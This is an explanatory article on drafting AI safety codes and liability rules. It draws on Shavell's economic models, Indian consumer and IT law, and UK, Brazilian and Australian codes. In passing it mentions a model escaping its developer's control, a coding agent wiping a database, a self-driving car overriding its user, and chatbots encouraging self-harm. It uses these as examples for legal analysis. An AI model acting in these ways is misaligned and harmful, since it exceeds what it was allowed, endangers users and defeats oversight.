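# Writing an AI safety code into statute: liability rules and adaptive oversight

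## What an AI safety code is and why it is paired with liability

An AI safety code is a set of safety duties for the companies and public bodies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Common duties include testing a system before release and reporting serious incidents. A legislature can write the duties into a statute or pass a statute that gives a regulator the power to write them. Liability law determines who must pay after an AI system has harmed someone. Many recent proposals, in India, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, combine safety duties with liability rules.

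The phrase "AI safety code" describes these proposals, but no prominent bill has it as a title. One of the closest in wording is a draft "AI safety law" that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had sent to American lawmakers by mid-October 2026. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. On liability, the CLAIM Act, proposed by the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Neither proposal was law in December 2026.

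Most AI legislation deals with subjects other than safety codes. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by US state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, on subjects from deepfakes to biased hiring software. India's government still preferred to rely on existing statutes in December 2025, but in July 2026 a senior official said that it would begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, 2026) points out that, until a statute arrives, Indian courts may have to fit AI harms into general laws on civil wrongs, consumers and information technology.

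### Statute, rules and company policy

India's IT law shows how the upper two layers of rules fit together. Parliament passed the statute, the Information Technology Act, in 2000. The government made the IT Rules of 2021 under that Act and later amended them to cover AI. The amendments are dated 10 February 2026 and took effect on 20 February. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* calls the result the country's first binding compliance regime specific to AI. By July the government had further amendments in draft, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). A government can usually amend rules faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but the rules cannot go beyond the powers the statute grants.

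The lowest layer is a company's own safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out tests and safeguards that the company says it will apply as its models grow more capable. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. A statute can make such policies binding by requiring companies to publish and follow them. Without that requirement, even a strict policy is not part of a safety code.

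### The legal terms

Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot, a clinic offers it to patients, and the chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a drug they need. The company is the *developer*, the party that trains an AI model or substantially changes it. The clinic is the *deployer*, a business or public body that uses an AI system or offers it to others. If the clinic had heavily retrained the model on its own records, it would also be a developer.

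What the patient has to prove depends on the rule of liability. Under *negligence*, the patient must show that the company or the clinic failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because it skipped tests that a careful firm would have run. *Product liability* makes makers and sellers answer for harm from a defective product, so the argument moves from the firm's conduct to the thing it sold. The patient must show a defect: a flaw in the design, making or warnings that leaves the product less safe than the law requires. Under *strict liability* in its plain form, care is beside the point, and it is enough that the chatbot caused the harm. (Lawyers often call product liability "strict" as well, because a careful maker can still lose. But the patient who cannot show a defect gets nothing.)

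Negligence is the usual rule, and the law keeps strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, treating it like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. AI may also change which rule governs a field without any change in the law. Liability for most road accidents today depends on a driver's negligence, *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) observes, and a self-driving car has no driver to blame.

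Under IT law, *intermediary protection* frees a platform from liability for what its users post if the platform meets certain conditions. In India, it must carry out the checks that the IT Rules prescribe. If our patient had read the bad advice in another user's post on a health forum, the forum could rely on this protection. The chatbot is a harder case because it composed the advice itself. India's government is reviewing whether AI companies should have the same immunity as social media platforms, according to Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it*.

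### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Liability and safety regulation both push a company to take care. Under liability, the company chooses its own precautions, knowing that it may have to pay if they fail, while under regulation an authority chooses them in advance and the company must comply whether or not anyone is harmed. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

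A company usually knows its own activity better than an official does, which favours liability. AI developers hold the training data, test results and usage logs, but they know less about their products than most manufacturers do. The policy analyst Dean Ball stresses in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A developer that underestimates a danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for every accident. A regulator that collected incident reports from all developers might spot such a danger sooner than any one of them.

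Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation over liability for the worst harms. Noema notes that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

Many AI harms are less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a car crash is. Curl and Rozenshtein describe victims who cannot afford a lawyer, and scattered groups whose losses are large in total but too small for any one person to take to court. They add that psychological harm can be hard to prove because the companies under suspicion often have sole control of the data that would show it. These obstacles weaken the incentive that liability gives companies to prevent harm. In theory, a court can make up for missing suits by raising damages. By Shavell's reasoning, if only one harm in four leads to a judgment, damages of four times the loss restore the incentive. However,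 this remedy fails once the larger sum exceeds what the company owns.

Cost can favour either liability or regulation. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But it incurs these costs only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator must inspect the safe and the unsafe alike. This favours liability for the many ordinary uses of AI. Only a small number of firms build frontier AI, however, and Ball argues that the state could follow their work without a massive increase in its capacity.

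### Why both tools can beat either one

A year before that article, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had worked out what happens when the law uses both. In the model a company spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

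x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Companies differ in *h*. Each knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are spread.

Liability alone gives too little care, because a company does not expect to pay the whole of *h*. If the chance of a suit is *q* and the company's assets are *y*, it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

instead, where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Regulation alone goes wrong in another way. The regulator cannot tell the companies apart, so it sets a single standard that suits the average risk. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

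In an invented example, *p(x)* is 1/(1 + *x*) and all sums are in millions of dollars. One developer could cause harm of 100 and another harm of 4,900. Both have enough assets to pay, but only one harm in four leads to a lawsuit.

| Tool | Care, safer developer | Care, riskier developer | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 69 | 158 |
| Liability alone | 4 | 34 | 198 |
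| Regulation alone | 49 | 49 | 198 |
| Both | 9 | 34 | 193 |

Regulation alone and liability alone each result in a social cost of 198. With both, the regulator can lower its standard from 49 to 9, the right level for the safer developer, and rely on the threat of lawsuits to move the riskier developer up to 34. The social cost falls to 193, a modest gain that is still far from the ideal.

The gain also depends on how much the threat of suits has weakened. If only one harm in 25 led to a suit, the riskier developer would spend just 13 of its own accord, the regulator would do best to return to 49, and liability would add nothing. If every victim sued and every company could pay, liability alone would give the ideal result. Shavell proves more generally that using regulation and liability together is best in the wide range of cases between these extremes, where the threat of suits is weakened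 but not too much.

AI harms probably fall across the whole range. A customer who loses money through a shop's faulty chatbot knows whom to sue, and the shop can pay. An engineered epidemic might leave no defendant able to pay. Shavell thought existing law broadly followed the same logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and putting major hazards to health or the environment under direct control. AI produces both sorts of risk, sometimes from the same model, which is the best reason for a code that uses both tools and changes the balance between them according to the harm.

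In the model, combining a safety code with liability works because the riskier company does more than the code requires, and it does so only because it can still be held liable. If complying with the code removed all liability, that company would do only what the code required, and the regulator would need to set a higher standard. Ball proposes protecting developers from liability for their users' misuse if they accept oversight by private, government-approved bodies and meet a heightened standard of care. Because this protection would weaken the incentive to exceed that standard, the proposal's success would depend heavily on how high the standard is.

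Shavell's analysis leaves out irreversible harm and the law's effect on what companies know, both of which matter for AI. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of election interference, since nobody can "un-vote", and they value prevention more highly for harms that are irreversible or very fast. Shavell's model also takes each company's knowledge as given, but a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look for risks, or not to disclose those it finds. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan makes this point in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that otherwise defends negligence as the main rule for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and calls for regulation under which officials or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate their risks properly. If that is right,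 a code most needs duties to test and to disclose, because the threat of lawsuits discourages both.

Some of the scholars whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite do not accept the pairing. Gabriel Weil holds that liability is the most suitable tool for regulating AI, while Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue for stronger transparency requirements instead because they think liability's limits are serious. Much of this dispute is about how often victims of AI would sue successfully (Shavell's *q*) and how much of their loss the companies could pay (his *y*).

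### What a drafter has to decide

A drafter who wants both a safety code and liability rules has to fit them together, and early choices limit later ones. The drafter first checks existing law, because a new duty may repeat or contradict something already in a consumer or IT statute. The drafter next chooses the code's legal form, including how much to fix in the statute and how much to leave to rules that a ministry can amend quickly. The drafter can then say which developers and deployers the code covers and what each must do.

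Liability raises the next four questions. Should a victim have to prove negligence, a defect or only that the system caused the harm? How can a victim prove a defect or its effects when the company holds the evidence? How should the developer and the deployer divide the damages? Does following the code give a company any protection in court? For oversight, the drafter must then decide who may revise the tests and thresholds, and on what evidence. Next, the drafter must provide for enforcement and find a source of money for victims when whoever harmed them cannot pay. Finally, the drafter should test the finished draft against a real incident to see who would have owed a duty and who would have paid.

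## Checking what consumer and IT law already covers

To find out what existing law covers, a drafter can take a realistic AI harm and ask the questions that a court would ask about it:

1. Is the AI system a product or a service?
2. Is the victim a consumer?
3. Is the loss of a kind that the statute covers?
4. Which party fits a role to which the statute attaches liability?
5. Does another statute shield that party?

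An unfavourable answer can end the claim, and the drafter can see from the question where it failed what a new law would have to change.

India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 is a good worked example because it codified product liability in India for the first time and applies to most things people buy. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the Act reaches AI. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras published it as a working paper in August. Two of the harms it discusses serve as test cases here. One is a chatbot that encourages a user to harm themselves. The other is a shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy, for example by promising a refund within 60 days when the shop allows only 14.

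Under the Act, a consumer can complain of defective goods or a deficient service and ask for a refund, a repair or compensation. The consumer can also bring a product liability action for harm caused by a defective product. In that action the victim may not have to prove negligence, but the conditions are narrower, and they cause most of the difficulties with AI.

### Product or service

Section 83 of the Consumer Protection Act allows a product liability action for harm "on account of a defective product", so a claim over an AI system depends on whether the system is a product. Section 2(33) defines a product as an article, goods, substance or raw material "in gaseous, liquid, or solid state" that has intrinsic value and is capable of delivery. A self-driving car easily fits this definition, but a chatbot that runs on a distant server does not. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas regards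 stretching the "gaseous, liquid, or solid state" wording to cover AI as speculative. India's Supreme Court held in *Tata Consultancy Services v. State of Andhra Pradesh* that software counts as "goods", but it was interpreting a state sales tax law, and the Consumer Protection Act defines "goods" and "product" separately.

Kumar and colleagues are more confident, and think the definition is probably wide enough to cover both AI models and the applications built on them. However, they quote the definition without the words about gas, liquid and solid, which are the main obstacle. A legislature can remove the doubt with one line, as the European Union did when it made software a product.

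A chatbot fits the definition of a service much more easily than that of a product. Section 2(42) covers services of any description, including banking, insurance, transport and entertainment, so a paid chatbot easily qualifies. A user can complain of a deficient service without showing that there was a product. The Act also allows product liability actions against service providers, but only those who provide a service in respect of a product, which again raises the question of whether a chatbot is a product.

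This matters little to the shop's customer, who bought something from the shop and dealt with the chatbot as part of the shop's service. It matters more to the victim of self-harm, because the rules for product makers are the most favourable to victims.

### Who counts as a consumer

Section 2(7) defines a consumer as someone who buys goods or hires services for payment, or who uses them with the buyer's approval. It excludes people who buy for resale or for a commercial purpose. Section 2(42) also excludes services provided free of charge, which Kumar and colleagues note may leave harm from free AI applications uncovered.

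The Act's most serious gap for chatbots is probably its treatment of free users, since there are so many of them. If a chatbot encourages a paying subscriber and a free user to harm themselves, the subscriber is a consumer under the Act, but the free user probably isn't. The free user might argue that their personal data counts as payment, but the Act doesn't say whether it does. A teenager using a parent's paid subscription would qualify as a consumer because the parent approved the use. If the teenager died, their legal heirs could bring the complaint.

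The shop's customer can pass this test even though the chatbot was free, because they paid for the goods it advised on. If a user attacks a bystander after a chatbot has encouraged the violence, the Act gives the victim no claim against the chatbot's maker, because the victim neither bought nor used anything. They would have to rely on the general law of negligence, or on a new right for third parties like the one Trahan's CLAIM Act would create in the United States.

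### Which losses count

The Act's product liability rules cover three main kinds of harm: personal injury, illness or death; damage to property other than the product itself; and mental agony or emotional distress that accompanies either. They exclude "any commercial or economic loss". Kumar and colleagues sort AI harms into three types and match each to grounds in the Act. The table gives their examples and grounds, and the last column adds the most likely obstacle to each claim.

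| Type of harm | Example | Grounds in the Act | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal injury | A chatbot encourages self-harm | Injury, illness or death, and accompanying distress | The user may not have paid for the chatbot |
| False output | A chatbot misstates a refund policy | Deficiency in service | The loss is purely economic, which rules out product liability |
| Loss of control | A coding agent wipes a database, or a self-driving car overrides its user | Deficiency in service, injury, damage to property | A firm that bought the agent for its business is probably not a consumer |

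The customer who was refused a refund has lost only money. That rules out a product liability action, because the definition of "harm", which applies only to product liability, excludes economic loss. The customer can still make an ordinary complaint that the shop gave careless information and ask for compensation, because "deficiency" is defined separately and includes negligence that causes a consumer loss. Existing law seems able to deal with this small, everyday claim.

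The Act clearly covers injury from self-harm, but not distress alone. If a chatbot frightened or deluded a user for months without injuring them, the user would have to persuade a consumer commission (the Act's name for its courts) that the distress amounted to an illness. People harmed by biased decisions face a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues list biased outputs among the harms the Act could cover, but a person wrongly refused a loan by a biased system has suffered an economic loss, so they could only claim that the bank's service was deficient.

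### Fitting AI companies into the Act's roles

The Act imposes product liability on manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that data providers and model developers could both be manufacturers. Companies that fine-tune a model for a particular use might be sellers, and companies that use the result to serve customers would be service providers. On this reading, the Act covers everyone in the supply chain.

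One company can fit several roles at once. A start-up that retrains another firm's model, sells it as a companion app and runs the service itself would be both a seller and a service provider on the IIT Madras reading. It could also be a manufacturer, because the Act extends that term to anyone who puts their own mark on a product that someone else made. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, manufacturers face strict liability for defective products, while sellers and service providers are generally liable only if they are at fault. The same company could therefore face different standards for the same conversation, depending on which role a commission assigned it.

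Indian Kanoon's *Section 84 in Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (2019) lists five grounds for holding a manufacturer liable: a manufacturing defect, a defective design, a departure from specifications, a breach of an express warranty, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The victim of self-harm would most likely rely on the design or warnings grounds. A missing warning is easier to show because the victim can point to what the app displayed without explaining how the model works.

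Design is harder, partly because section 2(10) of the Act defines a defect as a shortcoming in the quality, quantity, potency, purity or standard that a law or contract requires. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas gives the example of an AI baby monitor that reacts to a reporter's voice on television and tells the baby to go into another room. If no law or contract required the maker to guard against background noise, the fault might not count as a defect.

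A safety code would change that without any amendment to the Consumer Protection Act. Because the definition refers to any standard that a law requires, each testing or design duty in a code could become a standard by which consumer commissions judge AI products. A drafter who does not want this result will have to exclude it expressly.

In the refund case, the shop is the natural defendant, even if another company built the chatbot. When several people contributed to a harm, Indian courts have tended to hold the most visible institution responsible. In *Spring Meadows Hospital v. Harjol Ahluwalia* (1998), the Supreme Court held a hospital liable after an unqualified nurse's injection left a child in a vegetative state, though a doctor was also involved. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas warns that if courts do the same with AI, they may punish the company nearest to the consumer for a fault that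 arose elsewhere. This concern is weak when a shop's chatbot misstates the shop's own policy, since the shop knew the policy and could have checked the answers. It is stronger for a clinic that relies on a diagnostic model it could not examine.

Even with a defendant in a suitable role, the victim of self-harm must prove that the chatbot's replies caused the injury. Kumar and colleagues turn for support to a California case in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for the addictive design of their platforms, which had harmed a woman who used them as a child. The companies were expected to appeal. Kumar and colleagues caution that Indian consumer law deals more with contracts and how well sellers perform them than with design, so an Indian commission might not rule the same way.

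### Section 79 and AI-generated content

Another statute may still protect a company that is liable under the Consumer Protection Act. For online services, the most important is section 79 of India's Information Technology Act 2000, which protects intermediaries from liability only for third-party information. Section 79 applies despite other laws, so a platform can invoke it against a consumer claim.

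According to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), an intermediary keeps the protection only if it does not initiate the transmission, select its recipient or modify the information. It must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's rules. It loses the protection if it helps bring about an unlawful act or fails to remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice.

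A chatbot company could make a fair case on the first two points, since the user's prompt starts the exchange and only the user receives the reply. But the model writes the reply itself, so the company would struggle to argue that it leaves the information unmodified, or even that the information comes from a third party.

Some services fall in between. An AI search tool may quote a web page in one sentence and draw its own conclusion in the next. A companion app may host characters that users design but whose conversation the model generates. In the self-harm case, the app's owner would probably blame the user who designed the character. The shop has no comparable argument, because its chatbot was describing the shop's own policy.

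The government has not said clearly which chatbots count as intermediaries. In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots qualify, and whether the government would issue guidelines separating systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, replied that the answer depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That reading of the statute is defensible, but it gives a company or a victim little idea of who would win a case.

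Since the amendments of February 2026, the IT Rules have required intermediaries to take technical measures to stop users from creating or generating unlawful synthetic content, and to label the AI content they allow. An intermediary that fails to comply loses its protection under section 79. A duty to stop users from generating content makes most sense if at least some generative tools count as intermediaries. But a chatbot company may not count as one, in which case section 79 would not protect it even if it followed these rules.

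By November 2026, according to Business Standard, officials were considering a larger change that would withdraw the blanket protection from social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress what users post. A senior official argued that such a platform is "no longer just a pipeline". Only services that carry messages between users without interfering would keep the protection. The talks were at an early stage, and the change would require amending the IT Act.

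If ranking other people's posts is enough to lose the protection, composing an original answer should be too. But the plan concerns what users post, so a drafter who wants to settle how section 79 treats generated content should address it separately. Losing section 79 would not make anyone liable, because the section is only a defence. The free user whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm would still not be a consumer and would need another law to sue under.

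Other statutes can add liability instead of removing it. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas notes that the Securities and Exchange Board of India makes the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, regardless of where a fault began. India's medical device rules cover diagnostic software. A drafter needs to know about such rules before writing a general duty, because banks, brokers and hospitals may already be subject to different rules.

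### Whether India needs a separate AI law

In November 2025 the government published the India AI Governance Guidelines, a policy document without the force of law. According to Kumar and colleagues, the Guidelines call for using existing laws to govern AI applications and recommend a "graded liability regime" and more transparency about who does what in the AI supply chain. The government saw no need at that stage for a law covering all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

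Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, by contrast, described existing law as fragmented and possibly ill-equipped for AI. The two positions are closer than they sound. The firm deliberately took no view on whether India should have a separate AI law. It did favour writing guidance on liability into some statute, so that courts would apply it uniformly, and an amendment to the Consumer Protection Act could do that. It put forward five reforms:

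- Match each party's liability to its control over the AI system. The Consumer Protection Act already does this in one place, where it makes a seller liable if the seller had "substantial control" over a product's design, testing or manufacture.
- Redefine "product" to include software and AI models, and "defect" to take account of systems that are opaque or that change after sale.
- Help victims with proof, through disclosure of evidence, presumptions about causation and access to technical experts.
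- Consider protecting developers whose systems pass an independent certification, as a California bill, SB 813, proposed.
- Set up AI benches within existing courts, with technical advisers, and move to a specialist court only once the law has matured.

The last proposal draws on the failure of India's Intellectual Property Appellate Board, a specialist tribunal that had chronic vacancies and faced constitutional challenges until Parliament abolished it in 2021. The firm is also wary of copying foreign statutes, because the European rules depend on regulators with more technical capacity than India's may have.

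Of these reforms, the new definitions would help victims of self-harm the most, but only if they had paid for the chatbot. Free users would stay outside the Act unless Parliament also changed its definitions of "consumer" and "service". That change could expose every provider of free software to claims, including volunteers.

In August 2026, Kumar and colleagues judged existing law more favorably, writing that the Act "seems adequate" for AI cases as long as the systems are consumer-facing. They still wanted official bodies to study the gaps. Their view fits the refund case, but it is too favorable for free chatbots and for software that may not be a product, and no court has tested it. They noted that India had seen no AI-related consumer cases, and suggested this may be because consumers lack awareness and officials lack technical capacity. If so, better definitions alone would not produce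 many claims. They recommended that India's AI Safety Institute improve the technical skills of the consumer forums.

The paper also points to a part of consumer law that does not depend on victims coming forward. India's consumer regulator, the Central Consumer Protection Authority, has banned certain "dark patterns", interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. It has recently taken action over misleading advertisements and default settings. Kumar and colleagues suggest revisiting the ban to see whether AI creates new dark patterns, such as chatbots that coerce their users. A revised ban may do more to address small, widespread harms than any change to liability.

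The government changed its mind during 2026. According to Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026), its new AI governance group was preparing in April to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers. In July the IT Secretary, S. Krishnan, said that existing provisions had so far been adequate for problems such as deepfakes but that the time had probably come for separate legislation (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). Outlook Business describes an official review of gaps in the IT Act and the Guidelines, which includes the liability of companies that develop advanced models.

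On 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Two weeks later, he said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). The paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The IT ministry attributed the delay to recent developments in the most capable models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

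### The Australian Treasury's review

In October 2024, Australia's Treasury published a discussion paper for a similar review, covering AI and the Australian Consumer Law. Like India's Guidelines, the Australian approach relies on existing law adapting, but the Australian statute is clearer about software. It expressly defines software as goods, whether delivered on a disc or over the internet, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas explains. This removes most of the doubt that surrounds the word "product" in India.

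The Australian test for a defect is also easier to apply to AI. Goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than the public is generally entitled to expect, and a victim doesn't have to find a law or contract that set the standard. A court could ask whether people are entitled to expect that a companion chatbot will not encourage self-harm, and they almost certainly are. The baby monitor would probably also be defective under this test.

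Consumer law can deal with false information separately. The Federal Court of Australia ordered the travel company Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers about room rates through its algorithm's recommendations. Trivago was liable for misleading people, so nobody had to show that the algorithm was unsafe. A shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy could face a similar claim.

Australia had settled by definition the question on which an Indian claim might fail at the outset, but proof remains a problem there too. The victim must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defect, and the Treasury accepted in its paper that the opacity and unpredictability of AI systems can make this much harder. It raised the possibility of a presumption of causation, like one then under discussion in the European Union, and of stronger record-keeping duties.

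## Choosing the legal form of the code

A drafter who has found the gaps in existing law must decide where to put the duties that will fill them. The duties can go into a separate AI act, a new chapter of a consumer or IT statute, or a code that a regulator issues under an *enabling clause*. An enabling clause is a section of a statute that gives someone other than the legislature the power to make rules.

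All three forms could use the same wording for, say, a duty to test before release whether a companion chatbot encourages self-harm. But the form affects how soon the duty applies, who can change it and how a company can challenge it in court. The table compares the forms as they would work in India.

| | Separate AI act | New chapter in an existing statute | Regulator's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make | Usually longest, because every definition is new | Often shorter, because definitions and courts exist | A year or more after the enabling statute |
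| Time to change | Needs an amending act | Needs an amending act | Months |
| Who answers for it | The minister for AI, to Parliament | The minister in charge of the older statute | The regulator, and the minister if they can block a draft |
| Who hears disputes | Any court or tribunal the act names | Consumer commissions, or the IT Act's adjudicating officers | The regulator first, then a tribunal or court |
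| Grounds for striking it down | Breach of the constitution | Breach of the constitution | The same, or going beyond the enabling clause, or skipping a required step |

The last row matters most to companies planning a challenge. In 2015 India's Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which made offensive online messages a crime, because it violated freedom of speech. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule made under the same Act that provided for a government fact-checking unit, both on constitutional grounds and because the rule went beyond what the Act allowed. British courts can quash a regulator's code but cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

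### A separate AI act

A separate act can define "developer" and "deployer" once for every sector and cover harms that involve no consumer or online platform. Its weakness is that it would overlap with existing law, since a chatbot company would still be subject to consumer law, IT law and the general law of negligence.

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, deals with the overlap by largely keeping the existing liability rules. The Senate passed it in December 2024, after about 19 months, and it then went to the Chamber of Deputies. In the Senate's version, the Consumer Defence Code still governs harm to consumers and the Civil Code still governs other harm, so a consumer injured by a chatbot would sue in the same courts and under the same rules as one injured by any other product.

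This arrangement suits Brazil because its consumer code treats everyone injured by a defective product or service as a consumer, including bystanders. The same clause in an Indian act would leave bystanders without a consumer claim, and probably people who use the service for free as well. A drafter who borrows the clause first has to check who is covered by the country's existing consumer statute.

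### A new chapter in an existing statute

India's government has considered both replacing and amending its IT law. Lele's *Digital India Act to be more principle-based* reports that in January 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, promised to replace the IT Act with a less prescriptive, more principle-based Digital India Act. The ministry's blueprint that year mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024) reports that by late 2024 the ministry was also considering amending the IT Act, which would take less time than passing a new statute. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the Digital India Act as still a draft in May 2026. The government had meanwhile amended the IT Rules, which did not require a new act.

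If the code is added to an existing statute, that statute's courts and limits apply to it. A chapter in the Consumer Protection Act would give victims access to the consumer commissions, but a duty to test a frontier model for help with biological weapons would fit badly there. A bill adding a chapter to the IT Act could also settle how section 79 treats generated content, but it would leave the definitions of "consumer" and "product" untouched unless it also amended the Consumer Protection Act.

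The UK faces the same problem. Its Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content and services that search the internet. A chatbot that does neither, and doesn't generate pornography, falls outside the Act, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains. Ministers used a bill already before Parliament to seek a power to close part of the gap. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April, and section 248 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulations, but the gap stays open until they make those regulations.

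Because the host bill dealt with crime, the new power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit or assist certain offences. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Online Safety Act, calls this "a partial solution" because chatbots also raise problems of mental health and addiction (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*).

### The British codes: recommended measures

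In the Online Safety Act, Parliament set broad duties, such as protecting users from illegal content, and told Ofcom, the communications regulator, to write codes recommending ways to meet them. Section 49 requires Ofcom to treat a service as meeting a duty if the service takes the measures the code recommends for that duty. A service may choose other measures, but Ofcom will then examine whether they cover all relevant parts of the service and, where appropriate, protect privacy and free expression. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary.

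This gives a small company a clear way to comply and lets a large one use better methods of its own. Breaking the code does not by itself make a service liable in court, but under section 50 a court must take the code into account wherever it is relevant.

A new code goes through several stages:

1. Ofcom consults people who represent companies, users, children and victims, along with experts and several public commissioners.
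2. It sends the draft to the Secretary of State, who can order changes on limited grounds such as national security or public safety, but cannot require a particular measure.
3. The Secretary of State lays the draft before Parliament, and either House can reject it within 40 days. If the minister has ordered changes, both Houses must usually approve it.
4. If Parliament accepts the draft, Ofcom issues it and it takes effect 21 days later.

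The last two stages take at least two months, and longer if Parliament is in recess. Ofcom can skip consultation and the parliamentary stage for minor amendments if the minister agrees. In May 2026 the government announced that it would lay a larger amendment before Parliament on 1 June. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026), the amendment would require platforms to use image-matching technology to stop people from repeatedly sharing intimate images without consent. A British drafter can therefore add a specific technical measure to the code without amending the Act.

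The first codes took much longer. The Act became law on 26 October 2023, and HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) dates the first illegal content codes to 17 March 2025, almost 17 months later. Under section 51, the main safety duties did not apply until the first code for each was in force. The House of Commons Library expected full implementation only by mid-2027 (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

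Early results were also weak. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. The witnesses in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) mostly defended the Act's structure and criticised how it was being used. Jeremy Wright, a former Secretary of State, said that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. He also suggested that harms might be multiplying as fast as the regulator could act.

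Woods noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, such as removing illegal content and checking ages. Woods thought the regulator may have been "at sea" where Parliament had set only a general principle. This suggests that if self-harm testing matters to a legislature writing an AI code into law, the statute should name it and leave only the method to the regulator.

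### The Australian codes: drafts from industry

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft a code and submit it to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. The Commissioner can register the code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards", according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). If it does not, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. Registration makes a code enforceable, with civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

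The second set of codes, which protects children from harmful material, shows how the bargaining works. Industry had to submit drafts by 19 December 2024, but asked for and received an extension. In April 2025, the eSafety Commissioner told the associations that none of the drafts gave enough protection and set a final deadline of 20 May (eSafety Commissioner, *eSafety registers three industry codes to protect children from pornography*). The regulator registered three of the nine codes first and the other six on 9 September. Those six took effect on 9 March 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Australia Phase 2 Online Safety Codes registered by eSafety Commissioner*, 2025), almost 15 months after the original deadline for drafts.

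The six codes cover generative AI services and companion chatbots, some of which have allegedly encouraged self-harm and disordered eating, as the eSafety Commissioner's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* notes. Because its statute already covered a wide range of online services, Australia had enforceable rules for companion chatbots while British ministers were still seeking the power to make them.

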